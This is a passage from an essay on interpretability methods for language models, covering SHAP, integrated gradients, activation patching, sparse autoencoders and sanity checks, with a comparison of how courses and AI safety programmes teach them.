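The test also checks only the arithmetic. Maps from a black and a white baseline can both pass while highlighting different parts of the bird. Munn and Pitman nevertheless list changing the baseline among the ways to reduce a high approximation error. That may reduce the error, but the map then compares the image with a different baseline. Their plotting code then takes absolute values, which discards the signs. When Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the weights, the clearest change in the integrated gradients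 maps was in the signs, so a reader who wanted to repeat those tests would have to change that line of code first.

Code also goes out of date faster than theory. In Packt's *Technical requirements*, Bhattacharya tells readers to consult a separate file of SHAP errata before starting the tutorial. Packt's *To get the most out of this book* requires Python 3.6 or later, although support for 3.6 had ended seven months before the book came out. Masís had to switch to shap's newer interface between chapters of the same edition. Such problems are a small nuisance when the program stops with an error message. A changed default is worse, because the program still runs but gives a different explanation without warning.

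The handbooks therefore teach a workflow well but don't explain its output well. A reader can test the software by running the copy example for the row (1, 1). The second column, which the model does not use, should get an attribution of 0 under marginal sampling and 0.25 under conditional sampling. Testing the path-dependent method requires a tree that splits on the second column but whose output does not depend on it. These tests take only a few lines of code and would fit in any of the books' notebooks. Rerunning them after each software update would reveal a changed default.

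## Applying textbook methods to transformer language models

SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients require a fixed list of features and a single number to explain. A language model takes text of varying length as input and generates more text, so an analyst has to decide what counts as a feature, how to remove it and which output to explain.

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which is the starting value of the token's activation vector, called the residual stream. This vector passes through a stack of layers. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that each layer adds to the vector instead of overwriting it. Within a layer, attention copies information between tokens, and a block of ordinary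 neurons then processes each token's vector separately. The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. To write a reply, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

### Scoring the words of a prompt

In *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a post in his newsletter *Mindful Modeler*, Molnar points out that each of these runs is a classification, with one class per token in the vocabulary. His example is the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which has eight tokens. The most likely next token is "No", with a log probability of −1.018, or a probability of about 36%. An analyst can calculate Shapley values by treating the eight tokens as players and the log probability of "No" as the payout.

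This takes at least a couple of hundred calls to the model and requires log probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide. An analyst who sees only the chosen token will miss any change that leaves "No" as the most likely token.

Deleting words also creates odd text. Suppose two models score the sentiment of "The film was not bad", and the players are "not" and "bad":

| Text | Model 1 | Model 2 |
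|---|---|---|
| The film was | 0 | 0 |
| The film was not | 0 | −0.6 |
| The film was bad | −1 | −1 |
| The film was not bad | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For model 1, the Shapley value of "not" is (0 + 1.5)/2 = 0.75 and that of "bad" is (−1 + 0.5)/2 = −0.25. For model 2, they are 0.45 and 0.05. Both models give each complete sentence the same score, but "bad" counts against the film in one explanation and slightly in its favour in the other. This difference comes entirely from the models' scores for an unfinished sentence that no reviewer would submit, which is the same problem as the 20 m² flat with five rooms.

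Replacing a word instead of deleting it avoids leaving a sentence fragment. The SHAP software's example for GPT-2, *Text to Multiclass Explanation*, puts an ellipsis in place of removed words and explains each of the 100 most likely next words as a separate class. Molnar describes a Captum tutorial that replaces the place name "Palm Coast" with other place names and treats its three tokens as one player. He notes that this fixes the implausible sentences but changes the interpretation. The score then compares Palm Coast with other places and doesn't measure the effect of including a place name.

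The language chapter of Molnar's SHAP book, *Interpreting Machine Learning Models With SHAP*, has sections on defining the players, removing them, and experimenting with the masker, the rule for replacing removed players. Another section covers using logits instead of probabilities, which matters because a word's effect on the probability can depend on which other words are already present. For example, if two words each add 3 to a logit that starts at 0, whichever word is added first raises the probability from 50% to 95%, and the other raises it by less than 5 percentage points.

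Masís is more doubtful about SHAP for text. KernelSHAP is slow, and language models often have hundreds or thousands of features, so Masís suggests it could work when there are only a few hundred features and word order does not matter. Word order does matter to a transformer, because it distinguishes "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". For transformers, Masís uses attention visualisation, integrated gradients and an interactive tool.

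An attention plot shows how much weight one token gives to each of the others, but not the values those tokens supply. Suppose an attention head gives 90% of its weight to a token that supplies the value 0.1, and 10% to a token that supplies the value 5. The contributions are 0.09 and 0.5, so the plot highlights the token that contributes less. Sawant and Krejčí also warn that attention maps do not show whether the information is causally necessary for the prediction.

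### No natural baseline

Integrated gradients treats each number in an embedding as a feature, and the analyst adds up the scores within each token. The method needs a baseline for the embeddings, and text has no equivalent of a black image. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four candidates: all zeros, the embedding of a mask token, the embedding of a padding token, and the average embedding.

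Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a zero vector as the baseline. They admit that it is not a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a completely unimportant word would have an embedding of zero. Others use the mask token because some models, such as BERT, learn to fill in the words it hides. The padding token only makes texts the same length, and *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) warns that the token's untrained embedding could happen to be close to a real word's.

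*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compared mask and padding tokens as baselines for integrated gradients by feeding a model only baseline tokens. With 25 tokens, the output was 0.05 for masks and 0.80 for padding, so masks came much closer to the neutral value of zero. With one token, the outputs were 1.36 for masks and 1.40 for padding, so neither baseline was neutral. *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"* (2021) counts eight versions of integrated gradients for text, which combine two baselines, two numbers of steps, and a choice between probabilities and logits.

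Most chat models learn by predicting the next token, so they have no token trained to stand for a missing word. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) nevertheless masks words in these models' prompts, such as "green" in "He is a green hand", and says that masking avoids unnatural inputs. This claim is convincing only if the model's training included the same mask.

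*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) solves the baseline problem by changing how the model is trained. Its model, Steerling-8B, learns to restore masked tokens, so a masked prompt resembles its training data. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the benchmark average for similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. However, this method does not help explain models that have already been trained another way.

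The path from the baseline is also artificial, because most points on a straight line between two embeddings do not correspond to any word. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* reduces the problem by changing one word at a time and leaving the rest of the sentence intact, but it loses completeness. For the model x₁ · x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), ordinary integrated gradients gives each feature ½. Changing one feature while the other stays at 1 gives each a score of 1, so the scores sum to 2 although the output rises by only 1.

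### Explaining a whole reply

If the reply to Molnar's question has six tokens, there are 8 × 6 = 48 scores, one for each pair of input and output tokens. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) reduces the reply y to a single target, the sum of its log probabilities given the prompt x:

SLP(x, y) = Σₜ log P(yₜ given x and y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Because Shapley values are additive, an input token's score for this target is the sum of its six separate scores, so opposite effects can cancel. An input token that adds 2 to the log probability of one output token and subtracts 2 from that of another gets a total of 0 from those two.

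The formula also holds the earlier part of the reply fixed while the prompt changes. The SHAP software does the same in *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs*, where it is used to find which nationality in "I know many people who are …" makes "vodka" likely in the reply "They love their vodka!" This works well for one word in a set sentence, but it can hide the prompt's influence on a long reply. Suppose one word in a prompt makes the model begin with "No" instead of "Yes", and the rest of the reply follows from "No". With "No" held fixed, the prompt word gets almost no credit for the rest of the reply.

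*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses a graph to trace credit through the generated text. Its method scored best in all 40 faithfulness tests on two models and two data sets. The tests replaced sentences in the prompt with end-of-text markers, starting with the most important, and measured how quickly the probability of the original reply fell. A prompt full of these markers is very unusual, so part of the fall may come from the markers rather than the missing sentences.

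Other tests, such as the one in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), replace embeddings with zeros and have a similar weakness. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adds that a method can score better just because its altered prompts keep more information. For example, if a test keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, a method that gives every token 0.9 will preserve most of the prompt without identifying which tokens matter. Comparisons should therefore remove the same amount of text for each method.

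### Patching activations

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that many explanation methods simulate removing a feature and measure what changes. Activation patching applies the same operation inside a network. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and measures the effect on the output.

Take the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of". Let the output y be the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", and suppose a toy network computes it from three activations as

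y = a + 2 · max(0, b − 1) − 3.

In the Eiffel Tower run, (a, b, c) = (2, 3, 4) and y = 3. In the Colosseum run, (a, b, c) = (0, 0, 1) and y = −3. The table shows what happens when the Eiffel Tower values go into the Colosseum run one at a time:

| Activation | Effect of patching | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | +2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 |
| b | +4 | 0 × 3 = 0 | 4 |
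| c | 0 | 0 × 3 = 0 | 0 |

Activation c differs between the prompts, so a probe could use it to tell them apart, but patching shows that the network does not use it for this answer. Patching activation b alone changes the answer from Rome to Paris.

Exact patching needs a separate run for every activation, which takes a lot of compute in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each activation's gradient in the Colosseum run by the difference in that activation between the two runs. This is a gradient explanation with the second prompt as its baseline, and it fails in the same way as a plain gradient map. The slope for b is 0 until b exceeds 1, so the estimate misses the most important activation. Taking the gradient in the Eiffel Tower run instead gives 2 × 3 = 6, which is too high.

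Integrated gradients averages the slope between the two runs. For b, the slope is 0 for the first third of the way and 2 for the rest, so the average is 4/3 and the score is 4/3 × 3 = 4. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov applied this fix to circuit finding in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that accounts for a behaviour. Researchers can find one by scoring every connection, keeping the highest-scoring ones and checking whether the reduced network still behaves like the full one. Hanna and colleagues found that integrated gradients produced more faithful circuits than the single gradient, even though both methods' circuits overlapped heavily with those from exact patching, so a few missing connections can evidently matter a great deal.

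Patching results also depend on the choice of baseline. Comparing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum reveals the parts of the network that distinguish the two landmarks. It tends to miss parts the network uses for both prompts, such as those that detect that the answer should be a city. If the second prompt were about the Louvre, the correct answer would be Paris both times, and patching might find nothing.

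### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

Patching one number at a time is informative only if that number means something on its own. Many researchers believe that networks store more features than they have dimensions, by giving each feature a direction and activating only a few at once. They call this superposition. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It approximates an activation vector x as

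x ≈ Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ,

where the dⱼ are learned directions and most of the zⱼ are 0. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error plus a penalty λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) traces the idea to 1990s work on sparse coding in the visual cortex. Each direction also resembles a concept activation vector, but researchers work out what it represents afterwards, from the texts that activate it most, instead of supplying examples of the concept in advance.

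When several combinations of directions reproduce an activation exactly, the penalty determines which one the autoencoder uses. Suppose the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (0.6, 0.8). Adding 0.6 of the first direction to 0.8 of the second reproduces the activation exactly, with a penalty of 1.4λ. The third direction alone also reproduces it exactly, but with a penalty of λ, so the autoencoder uses the third. If the network had combined the first two, the autoencoder's decomposition would be wrong even though its reconstruction was exact.

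Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, link such features across layers. The researchers replace the network's blocks of neurons with transcoders, which compute each block's output from sparse features. They calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones on a particular prompt. In Sawant and Krejčí's example, a feature for Michael Jordan and a feature for sport combine into a feature for discussion of basketball. If the Jordan feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of strength 1.5 to the basketball feature, it contributes 3. This calculation is gradient × input applied to a local surrogate of the network. The graph therefore needs the usual check for surrogates: intervening on the original model to see whether it responds as the graph predicts.

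### The randomisation test returns

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, uncorrected for the thousands of comparisons it involved, found parts of the salmon's brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on a BERT model with random weights. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and looks for internal patterns that correlate with whether the review was positive. Many of the correlations are nominally significant, and a probe predicts sentiment better than chance.

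A correction for multiple comparisons would, according to the paper, remove the correlations, but the probe's success needs a different explanation. A random network still gives "terrible" and "wonderful" different vectors, so a probe can learn from its training labels which words are positive. If a probe reached 85% on a trained network and 70% on a random one, the gain from training would be 15 percentage points, whereas a comparison with the chance level of 50% would give 35. Comparing the trained network with 20 random ones takes little compute and can give a p-value as low as 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

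Heap and colleagues applied the same test to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder and used each description to identify which words activated the feature. Its scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model they tested. Scores were close to chance only in a control where every occurrence of a word got a new random embedding.

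The descriptions of the random network's features can be accurate, because the same word always enters the network with the same embedding and random layers preserve some of that information. A feature that responds to "Tuesday" can be real and easy to describe, but it reveals nothing that the network learned. Heap and colleagues found that trained and random networks did differ in the range of words their features responded to. In later layers, features in trained networks responded to a wider range of words, while those in random networks still responded to only one or a few. A high description score is therefore weak evidence on its own of what a network has learned, as is a saliency map with sharp outlines.

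The gap between trained and random networks was clearer in the smaller Pythia models, and earlier work had found a clear gap in single-layer transformers. A check that works on a toy model may therefore not work on the larger models that people care about.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They fixed either its directions or the patterns that activate them at random values, or let each direction move only a limited distance from a random start. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, the restricted versions did almost as well as normal ones:

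| Measure | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

One of the three restrictions, which requires each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, is weaker than it sounds. A direction can meet it and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to the start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. An autoencoder trained under this restriction may therefore have learned a good deal, so its success does not mean that random directions are as good as learned ones.

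Their experiment with artificial data is harder to dismiss because the true features were known. They built 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. This is troubling for safety work because an auditor may be looking for a rare feature. When all features were equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9%, so the method can succeed under favourable conditions.

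In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of whether sparse autoencoder features were useful in practice for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Classifiers built on these features did worse than ordinary linear probes on the model's activations, particularly on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The comparison favours probes in one respect, because the researchers already knew what they wanted to detect and had labels for it. Sparse autoencoders might still help to find concepts that nobody had thought to label.

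### More than one circuit

The same evidence can support more than one circuit as an explanation. Suppose a network outputs min(1, a + b), and both activations are 1 on every prompt in a test set. A circuit that keeps only a and a circuit that keeps only b both output 1, matching the full network. Neither circuit could be smaller, but they contain different components. Removing either activation alone from the full network leaves the output unchanged, so a careless analyst could also conclude that neither matters.

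*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, and distinguishes it from underspecification, where several explanations fit the same observations. Models A and B were an example of underspecification, since both predicted the price of every flat. Looking inside the network shows which explanation is right in that case, but it can't single out one mechanism when there is overdetermination, because the network contains all the rival mechanisms.

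*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied networks small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation and test each one against existing criteria. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, exhaustive studies like this found many incompatible explanations, even for random networks, and many circuits remained after researchers required them to be both faithful and minimal. Explanations can also take forms other than circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions work from the 1990s that described recurrent networks as finite-state machines.

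More varied tests can rule out some of the candidate circuits. In the example, setting a to 0 and b to 1 rules out the circuit with only a, because the network outputs 1 and that circuit outputs 0. The opposite setting rules out the circuit with only b, leaving the circuit with both. But if a and b always match on real prompts, these tests use states that never occur, and the analyst faces the familiar choice between being true to the model and true to the data.

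### Whether mechanistic work is a different enterprise

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in a position paper, *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, that researchers invent explanation methods before deciding what the methods are for. The team had a language model answer 20 questions about each of 617 papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. The second figure is unreliable because the team checked 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 88%, which makes the error rate about as large as the share being measured.

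They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Feature attribution was the most common type of method, used by 71%. Of those surveyed, 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 24% had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it, although these groups may overlap. About three quarters still found the methods at least moderately helpful.

The paper includes sparse autoencoders and mechanistic interpretability in its survey, but it mainly criticizes methods said to help people such as developers and auditors. It exempts research that studies model internals mainly for scientific understanding. Sawant and Krejčí also distinguish the aim of mechanistic interpretability from that of LIME and SHAP.

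On that view, Molnar applies the wrong standard when he complains that mechanistic interpretability "hasn't delivered", especially for users. He is right that someone who wants to know which sentence of a prompt produced a reply should start by changing the prompt, but a method for scoring prompts cannot find two circuits that perform the same function.

The exemption is reasonable for basic science and much less so for safety claims. If a company relies on a feature to warn of deception, its engineers need to know how often it fails, just as a lender needs to know whether its list of reasons is accurate. Uniqueness matters even in basic science. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that someone who believes a network runs one true algorithm still needs evidence that rules out the alternatives.

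Mechanistic interpretability has a different goal from the post-hoc explanation methods in textbooks, but the same standard of evidence applies. Mechanistic researchers are unusually well placed to meet it because, unlike neuroscientists, they can set any activation to any value and make as many randomized copies of the network as they need. Researchers who report a circuit should run the same search on a randomized network and report whether a different circuit performs equally well.

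## Courses, and whether AI safety students should learn these methods first

University courses in explainable AI usually begin with tabular data and images, while AI safety programmes usually begin with transformers. Some of the university courses never cover the internals of language models, and several of the safety programmes leave out LIME and SHAP. A student with only a few weeks for interpretability therefore has to choose which of the two approaches to learn.

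### Courses that follow the textbooks

Paderborn University's 2025 master's course *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* covers topics in almost the same order as Molnar's book. Students start with interpretable models, move on to global model-agnostic methods and then local ones such as LIME and SHAP, and finish with saliency maps and other methods for neural networks. The timetable has room for 15 weekly 90-minute lectures (22.5 hours), plus tutorials and a project. The topic list does not include probes or activation patching.

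LMU Munich's *Interpretable Machine Learning (IML)* is a free, self-paced online course with videos, slides, notebooks and solved exercises. It starts with dependence and interaction between features, and with common mistakes in applying the methods, so students learn about correlated features before they learn the methods that work poorly with them.

A seminar at Saarland Informatics Campus (2026) uses Molnar's book as a reference, as he intended. After one introductory lecture, each student studies one assigned paper, gives a 30-minute talk on it and does a related project.

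Other lecturers use the faults of one method to introduce the next. By the third lecture of the University of Cambridge's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), students had met SHAP and several kinds of saliency map. The lecturers then list three faults of feature attribution: single pixels often mean nothing to people, the maps do not suggest any action, and attackers can manipulate them. In response, they introduce TCAV and then ACE, which finds concepts without anyone supplying examples. ACE cuts images into patches at several scales, groups the patches by the network's activations, discards outliers and runs TCAV on each group. For the class "basketball", it ranked players' jerseys above the ball.

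The lecturers also criticise ACE because discarding outliers can remove concepts that matter for under-represented groups, and because TCAV's gradients measure only local sensitivity. Students can learn from the second criticism that moving from pixels to concepts does not fix the problem with gradients.

The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 20* (2024), from a course on trustworthy machine learning, covers saliency maps after LIME and SHAP, and then formal guarantees for explanations. The slides recommend multiplying the gradient by the input, partly because this can give simpler and sharper images. But the randomisation tests showed that much of this sharpness comes from the photograph, so students may learn to prefer a map for detail that doesn't come from the model.

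### How one teacher changed the order

In September 2024, Bau placed saliency maps between interpretable models and neurons. Bau explained that an interpretable model has simple computations and meaningful inputs, such as age or heart rate, while a deep network has neither. Saliency maps deal with the complicated computation by linking inputs directly to outputs, and researchers who study neurons look for units more meaningful than pixels. Feucht and Bau (2024) took up the search for meaningful units two days later in *Neuron Interpretation*.

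Bau's newer course at Northeastern University (2026) starts with the logit lens, which applies a language model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations to show which token the model would predict at that point. The course covers steering in week 2 and activation patching in week 5. The week 6 session on probes includes TCAV and control tasks, and week 7 covers integrated gradients. The readings include neither LIME nor SHAP.

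This change is weak evidence that the older order taught students badly, because the two courses have different aims. The 2024 material is a handbook of research methods. In the 2026 course, teams that included a doctoral student from outside computer science had one term to write a publishable paper on how language models encode a concept from a field such as law or biology, so they almost immediately needed tools for studying activations.

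### Programmes that start with transformers

ARENA (2026) trains people for technical work in AI safety. Its summer programme in London lasted five weeks, including an optional week on neural networks and one week on transformers and mechanistic interpretability. In the interpretability week, participants studied small circuits, probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs. They also used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The listed topics did not include LIME, SHAP or saliency maps.

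BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a free 30-hour course that covers much more than interpretability. The course allots 35 minutes of individual study to how AI thinks and two hours to interpretability in practice, followed by a group discussion. The core readings include an introduction to mechanistic interpretability and a critique of it. The practical part covers probing classifiers, probes for hallucination, and audits of language models for hidden objectives.

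University groups make similar choices. MIT AI Alignment's eight-week reading group, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), currently combines interpretability with evaluations in a single week, with attribution graphs and probes among the topics. UC Berkeley's graduate reading group, *AI Interpretability* (2026), spends 15 weeks on interpretability alone and still leaves out the classical attribution methods. It covers circuits in the third session and patching in the fifth.

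A mechanistic interpretability course at Stanford (2026) spends little time on the older methods. One of its ten taught sessions covers both input attribution and behavioural analysis, just before probes. Northeastern University's *Actionable Interpretability* (2026), a separate course from Bau's, has one session on cautionary results, which includes the saliency randomisation paper.

| Course | Time for interpretability | Place of LIME, SHAP and gradient maps |
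|---|---|---|
| Paderborn University | Up to 22.5 hours of lectures | A large part of the course |
| Northeastern University, Bau's course | One term | Integrated gradients in week 7 |
| Northeastern University, *Actionable Interpretability* | One term | One paper on how saliency maps fail |
| Stanford | Ten taught sessions, then guest lectures | Part of the third session |
| UC Berkeley | 15 weekly sessions | None |
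| ARENA | One week | None listed |
| BlueDot Impact | 2 hours 35 minutes, plus discussion | None in the core readings |

### The case for classical methods first

Few teachers have published an argument for either order. One exception is Bueff, Papantonis and colleagues (2022), whose *Explainability in Machine Learning* describes a course at the University of Edinburgh. They expect another method to overtake SHAP in popularity within a few years, but think the goals and challenges of scoring features will change much less. So they teach SHAP as one example of a broader category.

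Mechanistic research somewhat supports this view. A student who has worked through a saturated gradient by hand already knows why attribution patching can miss an important activation.

Classical experiments also need little computing power, though this is not much of an advantage. The Edinburgh notebooks run in a web browser and need no special hardware, but Stanford and Northeastern also give students notebooks for probes or patching.

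A better argument, absent from these course descriptions, is that students can check the answers to some classical examples. In the copied-feature example, a student can calculate every SHAP value from four averages and compare the results with the software's output. Toy transformers can have known answers too, but they take longer to build than a two-column table.

The record of failures is useful for the same reason. In 2018, researchers exposed a problem with saliency maps by randomising the weights of the models being explained, and years later others found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders. Someone who knew the earlier result would have had reason to ask for the same test before trusting a feature's description. This too is an argument for teaching the failures, but nobody seems to have tested whether students make the connection.

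Some students will also need the methods at work. Bueff and colleagues gave their course to data scientists in banking as well as to university students. In *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models*, Lučić (2022) calls it somewhat contradictory to interpret a model while treating it as a black box, but makes an exception for auditors who lack full access to the model. A graduate who audits lenders needs to understand SHAP's background data, though a researcher who has the model's weights may never need to.

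### The case against

The main objection to teaching these methods first is the time it would take. Paderborn's lectures take almost nine times as long as the individual study that BlueDot allots to interpretability. Even at ARENA, where participants work full-time, several said that they and others got through only about half of the interpretability week's material. Participants also asked for more on agentic coding, red teaming and AI control, and a week on LIME and SHAP would use time that could go to those subjects.

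*How ARENA course material gets made*, by someone who wrote much of that material, explains ARENA's rule that topics in areas such as interpretability should be active areas of research. ARENA left out exercises on causal tracing, an influential relative of activation patching, because research on it was no longer active enough. LIME would presumably fail this test too. But the rule exempts material that lays theoretical groundwork, which could include a session on how explanations fail.

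The rule also makes a course depend on what is fashionable. One ARENA participant asked whether the programme should reduce its emphasis on mechanistic interpretability because industry priorities had shifted. If the methods keep changing, students need a way to judge new ones, which strengthens the case for teaching controls.

Another objection is that the classical methods mostly answer the wrong question for safety. Northeastern University's *Week 0*, the introduction to Bau's course, stresses that a model's knowledge can differ from its output, citing research on DeepSeek models that encode information about sensitive topics but refuse to express it. SHAP could show which words in a prompt made refusal more likely, but a student would need to study the activations to find out whether the model encoded the answer.

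Learning these methods first may also give students bad habits, although nobody seems to have measured this. In tabular exercises, students score a fixed list of meaningful features, but finding the right units is often the hardest part of interpreting a language model. A student who is used to ranking columns may rank neurons or sparse autoencoder features the same way, without asking whether they are the units the network uses.

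Teaching a catalogue of methods can also encourage students to choose an explanation that suits their argument. In the Edinburgh course's final project, students apply at least two methods and try to convince a stakeholder to accept or reject a model. Since methods often disagree, students can report only the two that support their argument. A better assignment would set the question and the test before anyone saw the results.

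### What is known about learning

In the Edinburgh study, Bueff and colleagues surveyed 16 students after a course on explanation methods with ten lectures and four tutorials. Fourteen of them rated their understanding of the methods' differences, advantages and disadvantages at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers also looked at 19 students' SHAP assignments. All 19 passed, with at least six of eight questions right, but they had more trouble comparing feature importance and interpreting the plots than running the code.

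The study was small, and the researchers did not analyse the assignments systematically. The teaching material may also have caused some of the trouble. Its claim that ICE plots give more accurate relationships when features are highly correlated is wrong. In the SHAP notebook, students look for unfairness with path-dependent TreeSHAP, which can give a nonzero attribution to a feature that has no effect on the predictions.

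ARENA's 26 participants rated their competence in mechanistic interpretability at 3.7 out of 10 before the programme and about 6.3 afterwards. Their confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.3 to 7.9. These self-ratings are encouraging, but they do not measure how many participants could tell a correct circuit from a wrong one.

Experience does not reliably close this gap. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists who used explanations at work, and many had no sound way to choose between methods that disagreed.

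Students may learn interpretation better by reproducing published research. Lučić helped design a graduate course at the University of Amsterdam on fairness, accountability, confidentiality and transparency, built around a group project in which students do this. Lučić's thesis draws lessons from two academic years of teaching the course. Stanford's *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus* bases 75% of the grade on a project in which students recreate a key figure from a paper and explain it.

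Students can check their code against a published figure, but they can also perfectly reproduce a figure that is misleading. A student who recreates a sharp Guided Backpropagation map has learned to run the method, but will discover its weakness only by trying it on a network with randomized weights. Each reproduction should therefore include a control that the original researchers did not run.

No published study seems to have compared students who learned classical methods first with students who started with transformers. Bueff and colleagues believed theirs was the first paper on teaching the subject, and they had no comparison group. Students in Bau's 2026 course were invited to join a study of learning outcomes, but they all covered the topics in the same order.

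A fair comparison would assign students to an order at random, then ask everyone to find a planted error in an unfamiliar explanation. Suppose 50% of one group and 70% of the other would find it. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold, each group would need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.2² ≈ 90 students.

That is about seven ARENA cohorts in total. BlueDot, which has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, could recruit enough much faster.

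### Teaching the failures without the catalogue

Until someone runs that experiment, most AI safety students would probably do best to start with transformers and learn a few classical methods by studying how they fail. Northeastern University's course *Actionable Interpretability* comes close to this. Students cover probes and patching in the second session, and in January they read that sparse autoencoders can produce interpretable features from random transformers. They read the saliency randomisation paper almost four weeks later.

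A weakness of this plan is that students meet the general test after the special case. Reading about a failure also takes less effort than producing one, and the Edinburgh assignments suggest that students need practice in interpreting output. A short practical unit could address both problems by covering the classical failure just before the language model method it helps explain.

The unit below takes four two-hour sessions. Students need to know some PyTorch and to have built or studied a small transformer, which *New ARENA material* also recommends before its newer exercises. Before running any code, they write down the result they expect.

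| Session | Exercise | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draw saliency maps for an image classifier | Scramble its weights |
| 2 | Explain a model whose two inputs are copies | Set the inputs to different values |
| 3 | Train a probe for true and false statements | Balance the wording and randomise the labels |
| 4 | Patch the probe's direction into another run | Move the activation equally far in a random direction |

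For the saliency exercise, students can adapt the Captum notebook that Bau links to in his 2024 chapter. They compare the plain gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation before and after scrambling, computing one rank correlation on the signed scores and another on their absolute values. The two correlations should help them see why an integrated gradients map can keep its outline after its signs have changed. Students who finish early can plant a small bright square in the training images, as in the chest X-ray notebook, and test Grad-CAM on it.

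In the SHAP session, students calculate the copied-feature scores by hand and then check them with software. The teacher then hides a model that returns either x₁ or x₂ and asks which one it uses. The two are always equal in the data, so students query the model once at (1, 0), where an output of 1 means it uses x₁ and an output of 0 means it uses x₂. Students then imagine that x₁ and x₂ are two neurons that match on every prompt. A probe could read the same information from either neuron, so students would again have to set the two to different values to find out which one the network uses.

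The probing session uses statements about cities and countries, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". The teacher builds the training data so that "not" appears in 90% of the false statements and 10% of the true ones. A probe that detects only this word will be 90% accurate on new statements with the same mix. Its accuracy will fall to 50% when "not" is equally common in true and false statements, and to 10% when the mix is reversed.

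Students then run a control task in which each city has a fixed random label, and repeat the original task on a copy of the language model with random weights.

For patching, the students use pairs of statements that differ only in the country, and ask the model to answer "True" or "False". Let y be the logit for "True" minus the logit for "False". At a chosen layer and token, a_T is the activation for the true statement and a_F is the activation for the false one. The direction v is the average difference between true and false statements in the balanced data, scaled to length 1. Students replace a_F with

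a_F + [(a_T − a_F) · v] v,

which changes the activation only along v, and only as far as its value for the true statement. If y* is the new output, the share of the original difference that the patch restores is

(y* − y_F) / (y_T − y_F).

Suppose y is 4 for the true statement and −2 for the false one, and the patch raises y for the false statement to 1. The share is (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6 = 0.5. If the model gives nearly the same answer to both statements, the denominator is close to zero, so students should leave out that pair.

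The control has to use a step of the same length in a random direction. Copying the activation's component along a random direction would make the control too weak, because in a layer with 2,000 dimensions that component is typically about 1/45 as long as the full difference between the two activations.

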